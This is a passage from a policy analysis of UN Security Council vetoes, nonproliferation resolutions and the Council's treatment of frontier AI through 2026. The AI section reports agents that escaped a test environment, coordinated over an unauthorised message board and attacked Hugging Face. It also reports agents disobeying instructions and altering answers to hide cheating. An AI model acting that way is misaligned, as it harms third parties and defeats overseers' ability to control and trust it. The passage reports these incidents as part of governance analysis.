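On 28 March, 13 members voted for the extension, Russia voted against and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* summarises the speeches. Russia's representative said that the sanctions had no end date, hurt ordinary North Koreans and had failed to achieve their aims. He called the panel a Western weapon that relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. Russia had asked for the entire sanctions regime to expire after one year,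 but the sponsors refused. The American representative said Russia vetoed the extension because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

The American explanation fits the timing better. China and Russia had wanted to ease the sanctions on North Korea for years, and in May 2022 they vetoed new sanctions over its missile launches (The Korea Times, 2024). But Russia voted to renew the panel in 2023. Russia's relationship with North Korea then changed because it needed ammunition for the war in Ukraine. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites an estimate by the Open Source Centre, a British research group, that Russian ships have carried 8 million to 11 million rounds from North Korea since mid-2023.

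The panel closed on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions remained in force. That October, 11 governments, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, in October, covered North Korean cyber operations. The UN panel had included Chinese and Russian experts, as 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) points out, whereas the new team consists of the United States and its partners. Some Council members doubt that the team has the authority of a body created by the Council. The team can publish evidence, and Russia cannot close it with a veto, but governments that distrust the West can more easily ignore its findings.

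### Weapons in orbit, April 2024

In February 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a way to attack satellites with nuclear weapons, which President Vladimir Putin denied. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids its parties to place nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and all five permanent members are parties. The United States and Japan drafted a resolution that reaffirmed this obligation and called on states not to develop such weapons for use in orbit. The call was probably only a request, but it went beyond the treaty, which bans placing the weapons in space but not building them on the ground. The Arms Control Association's *States Should Affirm Support for Outer Space Treaty Despite Russian Veto* (2024) noted that the draft did not single out Russia.

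Five weeks of talks produced four versions of the draft resolution, which 65 states co-sponsored. At the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024), members first voted on an amendment from China and Russia calling on states to keep weapons of every kind out of space and to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven members supported the amendment, seven opposed it and Switzerland abstained, which left it two votes short of adoption. Thirteen members then voted for the draft resolution, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

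Nebenzia said that the ban had been in force for 57 years and did not need repeating. In his view, the West had singled out weapons of mass destruction to avoid discussing all other weapons, which was like putting a roof on a house before building the walls. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a country that followed the rules would refuse to reaffirm them.

Russia and China have promoted a wider treaty since 2008, so Russia's interest in one is real. Japan objected that nobody could verify such a treaty and that it would not cover ground-launched missiles, such as the one Russia used to destroy a satellite in 2021. But losing the amendment does not explain the veto very well, because Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone all voted for the amendment and then for the unamended draft. If Russia was developing the weapon that the United States described,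 the draft's request not to develop one would have applied to it directly.

In May, Russia proposed its own draft on all weapons in space, with six sponsors including China, North Korea and Syria (UN Security Council, 2024). It failed by the same seven-to-seven split, with Switzerland again abstaining, according to UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council*. The legal position did not change, because the 1967 treaty still binds Russia, but Russia's veto did some political damage. Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty* that it had increased concern about a Russian nuclear weapon against satellites.

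### Syria in 2013, and Iran two years later

On 21 August 2013 a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people in a suburb of Damascus. President Obama threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, the Syrian government's main protector on the Council, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and on 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan in Geneva. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with that treaty, then set a schedule for carrying out the plan.

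The Council adopted Resolution 2118 unanimously on 27 September, 13 days after the Geneva deal. The resolution made the OPCW's schedule binding on Syria, with inspections to begin by 1 October and the whole programme to be eliminated by mid-2014. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the UN Security Council (2013) that the text was "fully in keeping" with what he had agreed in Geneva and that the OPCW would lead the work. Each side got what it most needed, as the United States removed an arsenal without going to war and Russia averted an attack on its ally.

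They had disagreed about Chapter VII and compromised. The Council ordered Syria to cooperate without invoking the chapter, relying on the word "decides" and on Article 25. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) reported that the Council also said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply. Any such measures would need another vote.

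Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of them left the country in June 2014, and by January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed that the entire declared stock had been destroyed, much of it aboard an American ship. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *UN Security Council endorses expeditious destruction of Syria’s chemical weapons programme* (2013) adds that the mission ended in September 2014, while the OPCW continued to deal with production facilities.

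But the declaration was incomplete. In 2014 Syria admitted that it had left out research laboratories and a plant for making the poison ricin, and OPCW inspectors later found traces of nerve agents that it had never declared. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 suspected chemical weapons sites besides the declared ones. It is unclear how many of them ever held weapons.

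The Council never imposed the measures it had promised. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over earlier chemical attacks, and that autumn Russia vetoed several attempts to extend the joint investigation. The agreement worked for the weapons Syria was willing to admit to, a large share of its arsenal, but failed once it depended on Russia acting against Syria.

Resolution 2231 of July 2015 followed the same order. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, in a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union, and the Council endorsed it unanimously six days later. If a party to the deal reported serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that decision. Britain, France and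 Germany started this process, known as snapback, in August 2025. Only four members voted the next month to keep the sanctions lifted, so no veto was needed and the sanctions returned under the resolution's terms. China and Russia contest the procedure and do not recognise the committee in charge of those sanctions. Council members allocate the chairs of all committees as one package, and Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that this dispute had blocked every appointment that year, so the 1540 Committee had no chair.

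### When the permanent members consent

These cases suggest that the permanent members let the Council act when the duties fall mainly on others, or when the rivals among them have already made a deal. They seem to block a draft that would cover their own programmes or take the Council into a subject they want it to stay out of. The table compares this rule with the decisions discussed so far.

| Decision | Whose conduct it mainly concerned | Position of the permanent members | Result |
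|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Private persons, and states with weak controls | Own arsenals safe | Unanimous |
| Syria, 2013 | Syria | American-Russian deal first | Unanimous |
| Ebola, 2014 | Donors, and states closing their borders | No quarrel over the outbreak | Unanimous |
| Iran, 2015 | Iran | Deal among all five first | Unanimous |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Combatants in other countries | China and the United States in dispute over WHO | Unanimous after months of delay |
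| Climate, 2021 | The Secretary-General and UN missions | Russia opposed the subject | Veto |
| North Korea panel, 2024 | North Korea and its trading partners | Russia under investigation | Veto |
| Weapons in orbit, 2024 | States able to put weapons in space | Russia accused of developing one | Veto |

Whether a draft was binding explains very little about how the permanent members voted. Resolutions 1540 and 2118 imposed heavy duties and passed without a dissenting vote, while the three vetoed drafts consisted of requests, reminders and a renewal. A sponsor who softens a draft's wording to win over a permanent member may therefore be conceding the wrong thing. Broad support outside the Council did not help either. In May 2026, a draft by Bahrain and the United States on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz apparently had 138 co-sponsors, but it never came to a vote because China and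 Russia had concerns.

The climate veto fits the rule worst. The draft affected no Russian programme. It would have widened the Council's remit, but so did the Ebola resolution, which Russia co-sponsored. Russia had also accepted references to climate change in a 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad region. Adding that Russia did not want this particular extension would make the rule fit, but the rule would then explain almost nothing, because the same could be said of any veto.

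What each text could lead to may better explain the votes. The Ebola finding concerned one outbreak in three countries that had asked for help. The climate draft was general and had no end date. Russia could reasonably have expected other drafts to follow it and, as one of the largest exporters of oil and gas, had much to lose from them. Nebenzia did not mention emissions as a reason for his vote, but Kenya's ambassador, speaking after the veto, urged the Council to have the courage one day to "deal with the major emitters".

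The rule also does not account for allies. In April 2026 China and Russia vetoed a Bahraini draft that encouraged states to coordinate the defence of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, although it had nothing to do with their own programmes. They argued that it might legitimise the use of force and that it ignored the American and Israeli attack on Iran that had started the crisis. The United States has vetoed drafts on Gaza to protect Israel, and in March 2024 the Russian delegate counted four such vetoes in five months. "Own programmes" should therefore read "own programmes and those of close partners", which leaves less room for agreement.

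All three vetoes examined here were Russian, and China abstained each time. Since Russia's vote was enough to defeat each draft, China never had to decide whether to block one alone. Its abstentions are therefore weak evidence that it would allow similar texts to pass.

Agreement has also become rarer. The Council adopted 84 per cent of its resolutions unanimously between 2014 and 2023, but only 61 per cent in 2025 and eight of 14 in the first half of 2026. It adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991. Every major success in the table dates from 2015 or earlier, so a sponsor today could not count on the same goodwill.

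The two great-power deals are encouraging in one respect, because the United States and Russia reached both while at odds over much else. The Iran deal came a year after Russia annexed Crimea. But both deals disarmed or restrained a third country. The Council did not limit a permanent member's own programme in any of these cases, so none is a direct precedent for rules on frontier AI, whose leading developers are American and Chinese.

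### Protection after adoption

A permanent member that votes for a binding rule and later breaks it has violated the Charter like any other state. But the Council needs a new resolution to condemn the breach or impose sanctions, and the permanent member can veto it. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in decisions on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member may vote in its own case under Chapter VII.

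Russia's trade with North Korea is the clearest example. Russia voted for the resolutions that forbid states to buy North Korean arms. When the panel of experts began to report that Russia was buying them, Russia could not repeal the ban, because the other permanent members would have vetoed that, but it could end the panel by voting against its renewal.

Because any permanent member can veto a new resolution, a rule without an end date stays in force by default, but a monitoring body with an end date closes unless all five allow it to continue. Sponsors often accept an end date to make the first vote easier to win, as with the 1540 Committee in 2004, but each renewal then gives every permanent member a chance to end the monitoring or demand concessions for continuing it. A long mandate reduces that risk, as does snapback, under which sanctions return by default. However, the dispute over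 Iran shows that two permanent members can still refuse to recognise the result and hold up the committees.

### The Assembly's right to a debate

In April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a rule proposed by Liechtenstein. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must call a debate within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. The state that cast the veto may speak first, and the Assembly invites the Council to send a report. No state has to change its vote, and the Assembly cannot adopt the defeated draft in the Council's place.

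The climate veto came four months too early for the rule to apply, but both vetoes of 2024 triggered it. The Assembly debated the veto on the North Korea panel before the Council voted on weapons in orbit, and Russia still vetoed the weapons resolution, less than four weeks after the North Korea veto. These debates add little information about the permanent members' reasons, which they already explain in the Council chamber. But they let states outside the Council respond, and they make a veto somewhat more embarrassing for a government that wants those states' support on other matters.

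The rule applies only when a member casts a veto. When China and Russia objected to the mine-clearing draft in 2026, its sponsors dropped it, so the Assembly had no veto to debate. The rule therefore gives sponsors who expect a veto another reason to insist on a vote.

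## AI before the Council, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and had held at least four more by early December 2026, the last of them on new technology in general. As far as the public record shows, it has adopted no resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI, and no member is known to have circulated a draft of either. The speeches at these meetings give a fair idea of how the five permanent members would receive a draft resolution or statement.

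### Many speeches and no Council text

| Date | Led by | Format and subject | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Britain | Formal meeting on AI | Speeches |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Formal meeting on AI | Speeches |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate on AI | Speeches |
| 31 December 2025 | Slovenia | Joint statement on AI | A text from four of the fifteen members |
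| 2 September 2026 | Council members | Informal dialogue on AI in conflict prevention and resolution | No known text |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Ministerial briefing on frontier AI risk | Speeches |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Open debate on conflict resolution and new technology | Speeches |

Each formal meeting took place because the country holding the monthly presidency chose the theme. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the South Korean debate under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a broad standing item. The United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), the official record of the American meeting, has the same heading. Members have therefore never had to agree that AI deserves its own agenda item. But the Council may also go without formal meetings on AI when presidents prefer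 other themes. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) dates the second formal meeting 17 months after the first. In between, Albania and the United Arab Emirates held a meeting on AI's role in hate speech and disinformation under the Arria formula, which lets any member host an unofficial gathering.

At the British meeting in 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating a new UN body for AI and asked states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the American meeting the next year. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British delegate, Kariuki, thanked him for American leadership in AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI.

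By the time President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the debate of September 2025, Donald Trump had returned to office and the American position had changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in a speech of under five minutes that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI, according to the summary in the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. The debate had modest aims to begin with. South Korea wanted to foster a "shared understanding" of the technology, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate's second session. Guterres told members that AI would influence peace and security in any case, and that the question was how they would shape that influence (Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025)).

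Slovenia wanted a written statement on AI before its two-year term ended, and on 31 December 2025 it issued one jointly with Denmark, France and Greece. The statement recognised both AI's potential for peace and the risks of using it irresponsibly, but it commits only the governments that signed it. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomed the statement. Britain and South Korea, which had each convened a meeting on AI, did not sign it.

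The Council has agreed on a few texts about related subjects. In 2021 it recognised technology as a possible "force multiplier" for peacekeepers, and in October 2024 it issued a presidential statement on scientific developments. A presidential statement on terrorism, the first in five years, was due for adoption on 11 September 2026. Its few phrases on terrorists' use of new technology had caused tense talks among members, according to *Security Council LIVE* (2026), Global Issues' live page on that day's meeting. A statement on frontier AI would be even harder to agree on, since it would concern the permanent members' own companies.

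### What the four speakers asked for in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. France held the Council's presidency that September and invited ministers to a briefing during the General Assembly's busiest week. Security Council Report called the briefing the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

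Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first. He said that agents from leading companies had disobeyed instructions, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he told the ambassadors. He identified three dangers, which were catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and the loss of human control. In response he asked for the following:

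- licensing of frontier AI;
- a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one;
- international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and for fast, accurate reporting and classification of incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

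Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his three proposals. First, he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit non-state actors from developing these weapons, whatever tools they use. Second, he proposed evaluation and verification systems, so that states could assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their promises. Third, he proposed common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying states of incidents that matter for global security.

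Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company the agents had attacked, was less alarmed by powerful AI itself. He thought the biggest risk was its "asymmetry", meaning that attackers and defenders, and different companies and countries, would have very unequal access to it. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, and wanted wider use of open-source tools. He warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery or talk of AI as if it were human.

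All four wanted better information about incidents, but they had different kinds in mind. A notification like Amodei's could be a short message between governments. Delangue's traces would let outsiders reconstruct an attack step by step and reveal much more about how a company's systems work. Only Bengio is reported to have asked for licensing, which was the most demanding request made that day.

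Commercial interests may have shaped some of these requests. Common testing standards would also apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors, and wider use of open-source models would help the company that hosts them. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but replied that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. That is a good answer about the facts, but it doesn't settle which rules should follow.

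It is less clear what the speakers wanted from the Council itself. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be...*, that Altman and Amodei wanted countries to set safeguards through the Council. But the specific requests Xinhua lists are for agreements, standards and channels of communication, any of which the G20, a treaty conference or a group of willing governments could provide without a Council vote.

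Bengio came closest to the language of the Charter. He told the members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The word "threat" has no legal effect when an outside speaker uses it.

### Why France brought the subject to the Council

France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that, by this reasoning, AI falls within the Council's remit.

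The argument is cautious and fairly strong for two of the three fields, biological and chemical weapons. Since 2004 the Council has treated their spread, including to private persons, as a threat to peace. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would be a new source of that threat, so France did not need to persuade anyone that software is itself a security matter. The Council's position on cyberattacks is less settled, though an attack that shut down a country's power grid would plainly concern it.

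But France had called the meeting to discuss loss of control as well as malicious use, and its argument about expertise covers only malicious use. If a company's agents act against their developer's wishes, there may be no weapon and nobody who intended the harm. Loss of control therefore needs a separate argument. Bengio offered one in his speech when he said that the danger crosses borders and no state can contain it alone. Russia rejected similar reasoning about climate change in 2021.

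The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared AI to the atom at the start of the nuclear age. He said that the world must now regulate AI, as it had regulated the atom, to benefit from it and avoid the worst. The comparison is of limited help to the Council because states built most nuclear regulation through treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Council adopted no general rules on private actors until 2004, nearly six decades after Hiroshima.

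### What the permanent members want

The United States was the clearest in rejecting new international rules. Kratsios told the September briefing that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and instead offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. The day before the briefing, President Trump had told the General Assembly that proposals for international oversight were a "globalist scheme".

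The American objection is more about who would control AI than whether governments may control it. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as Amodei and Altman head...*, reports that Trump had recently claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies while dismissing an existential threat as a hoax, and that his administration had stalled the release of one Anthropic model. A sponsor might therefore meet part of the objection by stressing that each state would write its own licensing law, as France did for penalties in 2004. But the Council would still be ordering the United States to have such a law, which Kratsios ruled out.

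American policy has changed before. The United States switched sides on climate and security between 2020 and 2021, and its allies praised the leadership of the government that chaired the 2024 meeting and led the first Assembly resolution on AI. Even in 2024, however, the resolution Washington promoted was not binding. Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping. As a permanent member, the United States can veto a resolution even if no other state supports it in doing so.

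China wants the UN to play a central role in governing AI. It said so at the first meeting in 2023, and the Center on International Cooperation described China's position at the September 2026 briefing as the opposite of the American one. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarised the speech by China's ambassador, Fu Cong, in general terms. According to the report, he called for solidarity, equal weight for development and security, and AI that benefits humanity.

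China's support for UN governance of AI falls short of accepting binding rules on Chinese developers. Before the Assembly opened, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, and neither China nor the United States joined them. China risks little by supporting UN governance while the United States can veto strict rules. A forum where every state has a voice also suits a government that presents itself as a champion of developing countries. The extent of China's support will remain unclear until a draft contains duties for leading Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. France invited both companies to make statements at the September briefing, but neither was among the four outside speakers whom Xinhua named.

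In 2023, Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. 尚 and 谭 report that its deputy ambassador took a similar position at the September 2026 briefing. He said that reducing the risks of AI depends first on human control over what it does, and that states should decide those controls nationally. He added that any international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

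Those conditions would make binding rules very difficult. Under consensus, one objection can stop a text, as Russia's have in the 1540 Committee. An intergovernmental process also keeps companies out of the negotiations, though they hold most of the technical knowledge. Russia has no developer in the same class as the American and Chinese leaders, so it probably wants to limit the Council's reach and avoid rules written in the West more than it wants to protect an industry.

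France asked states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and supervision, and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Barrot said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. France was the only permanent member to both sign the joint statement of December 2025 and convene a meeting on frontier AI risk.

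Britain shares the aim but prefers a different forum. The Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, said the heads of the AI companies were right to tell governments not to leave the prevention of disaster to the companies. He wanted governments to make sure that AI was safe, companies were open about their work and states could guard against accidents. He promised to pursue a single set of global standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The year before Miliband's remarks, David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister, told the Council that "resilience" was the only way forward (United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*).

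Britain may have chosen the G20 for its plan for common standards because the group includes every country with a leading AI developer and has no veto. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block a text there too, and G20 declarations are not binding. If even Britain takes its plan outside the Council, a binding Council resolution has at most one active supporter among the five permanent members. At present, the United States would almost certainly veto such a resolution, and Russia probably would too.

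### The American and Chinese arrangement on incidents

On the day of the September briefing, Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. Before the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October, the Center on International Cooperation had described the outcome as "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

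A notification mechanism helps governments manage an accident, but it does not restrict what companies may train or release. If an AI agent built in one country attacked a bank or a power grid in the other, a prompt message that it was an accident could stop the victim from treating it as a deliberate attack. The mechanism's value depends on whether the two governments can agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, how soon to report them, and whether an incident inside a private company counts before the government itself knows about it. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971 to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

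The legal status of what Trump and Xi agreed depends on the form the two governments gave it. A promise between leaders during a state visit is normally political, like the November 2024 understanding in which President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Either side can abandon such a promise without breaking international law. If Trump and Xi intended a binding agreement, Article 102 of the UN Charter requires the two governments to register it with the UN, and neither can invoke it before a UN body until one of them has done so.

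Neither government appears to have asked the Council to endorse the arrangement. A hotline between Washington and Beijing does not require the Council's authority over a third country, as the deals on Syria and Iran did. Still, the arrangement is the first evidence that the two governments can agree on anything about the risks of frontier AI, and it covers incident reporting, which all four speakers raised in New York. The United States accepted it in the same month it rejected global governance, which suggests that Washington objects less to some kinds of international commitment when it negotiates them directly with its main rival.

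### States without a say

In the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Equitable access was a prominent concern, alongside control and accountability. Guterres also raised access at the open debate on 24 November. Latvia convened that debate, having made new technology one of the priorities of its first Council presidency (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026)). Guterres said that most states, including many developing countries, had "had little say" in the technologies that would shape their futures. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also quotes his warning that an AI divide could lead to other divides.

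Developing countries can be excluded from AI because they lack chips, electricity and skilled staff, and they can also be excluded from making the rules for it. A Council resolution would not improve access and might worsen it, if licensing or export controls made advanced models harder to obtain. It would also be open to the complaint that India and Egypt made in 2004, because fifteen governments would legislate for 193. The choice of speakers in September gave critics another reason for concern, since three of the four ran American companies and the fourth was Canadian.

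Elected members have nonetheless done much to keep AI before the Council. South Korea and Latvia each held a high-level debate on it, and three of the four governments behind the joint statement held elected seats. These are mostly rich countries, and support for binding measures in the leaders' call of September 2026 also came mainly from Europe. A sponsor would therefore still have to win over African, Asian and Latin American members to reach nine votes, even if no permanent member used its veto.

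In November, Guterres asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and safeguards to match. He also asked them to work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight, and to hold companies to account as governments do in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. He told the Council that it had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technology from destabilising international peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility, but there is no report that he asked for a Council resolution on frontier AI.

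His call for a treaty on autonomous weapons shows how long such requests can take to succeed. He had set 2026 as the target, but a push by about 100 countries to begin negotiating a binding instrument fell short in Geneva a week before the debate, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a page on the November meeting. He repeated his request for a treaty despite that setback.

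### The Assembly's Panel and Dialogue

Guterres wanted states to cooperate through two bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report on the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting open to every member state and to companies and researchers. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the Dialogue's launch in New York that September as part of a major UN effort to assess AI and consider curbs on it.

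The Panel has already been useful to the Council. As the Assembly opened in September 2026, the Panel published a brief on how the OpenAI agents had escaped their tests, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face. Days later, its co-chair explained the risks to the Council in person. Governments without their own AI experts can now work from the same account as those that have them, and no company or permanent member controls the body that produced it.

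But the Panel's terms allow it only to inform policy, not to prescribe it. It cannot require a company to open a model for testing or hand over records, so it depends on what developers disclose and outsiders discover. It also covers only non-military AI. That limit is hard to apply to frontier models because the same model can write business software and help choose military targets. Guterres told the Council that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring.

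The Dialogue gives all 193 UN members a seat, which the Council cannot do, but it has no power to bind them. It could help states agree on a definition of an AI incident or a testing method, which a later treaty or resolution might adopt. Resolution 1373 drew on a treaty that states had already negotiated, and a Council text on AI would be easier to defend if its main terms came from a process open to all members. Such a process would take years, and the United States has shown little interest in one. Daniel Forti, who oversees UN affairs at Crisis Group, told the Associated Press that the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been shut out.

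### Aware but unwired

The NYU Center on International Cooperation subtitled its study of the Council *Aware but Unwired*, meaning that members know about AI but have not organised themselves to deal with it. The study identifies four gaps besides the uncertainty over what would count as a threat under Article 39. The Council has no structured access to technical advice on AI. It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries. Its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm. The Council has also fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

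Attribution is probably the most serious of these for any binding rule. The Council's usual methods depend on a known actor whose conduct investigators can trace. After an attack by an AI agent, investigators would have to separate the parts played by the developer, the user and the model, and much of the evidence would be on a private company's servers. A state accused of failing to control its developers could dispute every step of the attribution.

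Members have since begun to address the lack of technical advice. On 18 November 2026 a new informal group of experts on technology and security held its first meeting. Such a group can question specialists and help smaller delegations prepare, but it cannot take decisions for the Council.

The study advises the Council to adapt what it already has, for example by holding regular briefings on AI and making wider use of its existing expert bodies. It argues that a dedicated subsidiary body or agenda item would need more agreement among the permanent members than currently exists. For an agenda item, the obstacle is political rather than legal, because the veto does not apply. A sponsor could therefore put AI permanently on the agenda over American objections, but this might harden Washington's opposition to more ambitious measures.

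According to the study, using AI to help the Council with conflict prevention and peacekeeping, the subject of the informal dialogue of 2 September, is likely to meet the least resistance. Permanent members are more likely to oppose rules on military AI, which several of them are developing. The statements of September 2026 suggest that at least two would also oppose binding rules on civilian frontier models.

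The study also argues, more hopefully, that the Council's debates may help create law without a resolution. Customary international law develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Governments may gradually turn ideas such as "meaningful human control" into rules, or at least into language for a future treaty, by repeating them in the Council, the Assembly and UN reports.

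A custom could form on human control over the use of force, where many governments use similar words. It is much less likely to form on frontier AI. Few states have licensing or testing laws that could count as consistent practice, and speakers in the Council disagree on whether international rules should exist. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it, and the United States has objected in the Council in two successive years.

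## A resolution on frontier AI modelled on Resolution 1540

Customary international law is unlikely to produce rules on frontier AI soon, so a government that wants binding duties would need a treaty or a Security Council resolution. If it went to the Council, its lawyers would probably start from Resolution 1540. That resolution, adopted in 2004, already applies to some uses of AI.

### What Resolution 1540 already covers

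Paragraphs 1 and 2 of Resolution 1540 apply whatever tools people use, and the duties they impose do not depend on a control list. A member of a violent cult who uses a chatbot to plan the production of a nerve agent is trying to make a chemical weapon, and paragraph 2 requires every state to have a law against such attempts. Anyone who adapts a model for the cult, knowing its purpose, is assisting the attempt, which states must also prohibit. A government that gave the cult access to a model for this purpose would breach the ban in paragraph 1 on "any form of support".

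If a stranger misuses a general-purpose model, its developer has helped in a loose sense, but the resolution does not specify what an accomplice must know or intend. Criminal law in most countries requires at least knowledge, so paragraph 2 probably does not cover a developer who was merely careless.

A duty on developers to take precautions would have to come from paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, which requires states to establish domestic controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials. A footnote to the resolution defines related materials as those that "could be used" for these weapons and are covered by a relevant treaty, arrangement or national control list.

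A sufficiently capable model could meet the first condition, since the definition includes technology as well as materials and equipment. The second condition is the obstacle. None of the three weapons treaties mentions AI models. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of about 40 governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items, lists particular organisms, chemicals and equipment, and related technology and software, but not general-purpose models. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use goods more broadly, changes its lists by consensus, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) records accusations that Russia has blocked updates.

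That leaves national lists, and governments are free to choose what goes on them. Neither the resolution nor the 1540 Committee requires any particular list, according to a World Trade Organization guide to export rules (WTO). A state that never lists AI models therefore has no clear duty under paragraph 3 to control them.

### Four months on the American list

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added some model weights to the American export control list through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that dealt mostly with chips. The listing covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if training had used more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for most destinations, with an exception for companies from close allies. Officials argued, among other things, that such models could make it easier for non-experts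 to develop weapons of mass destruction. On 13 May, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

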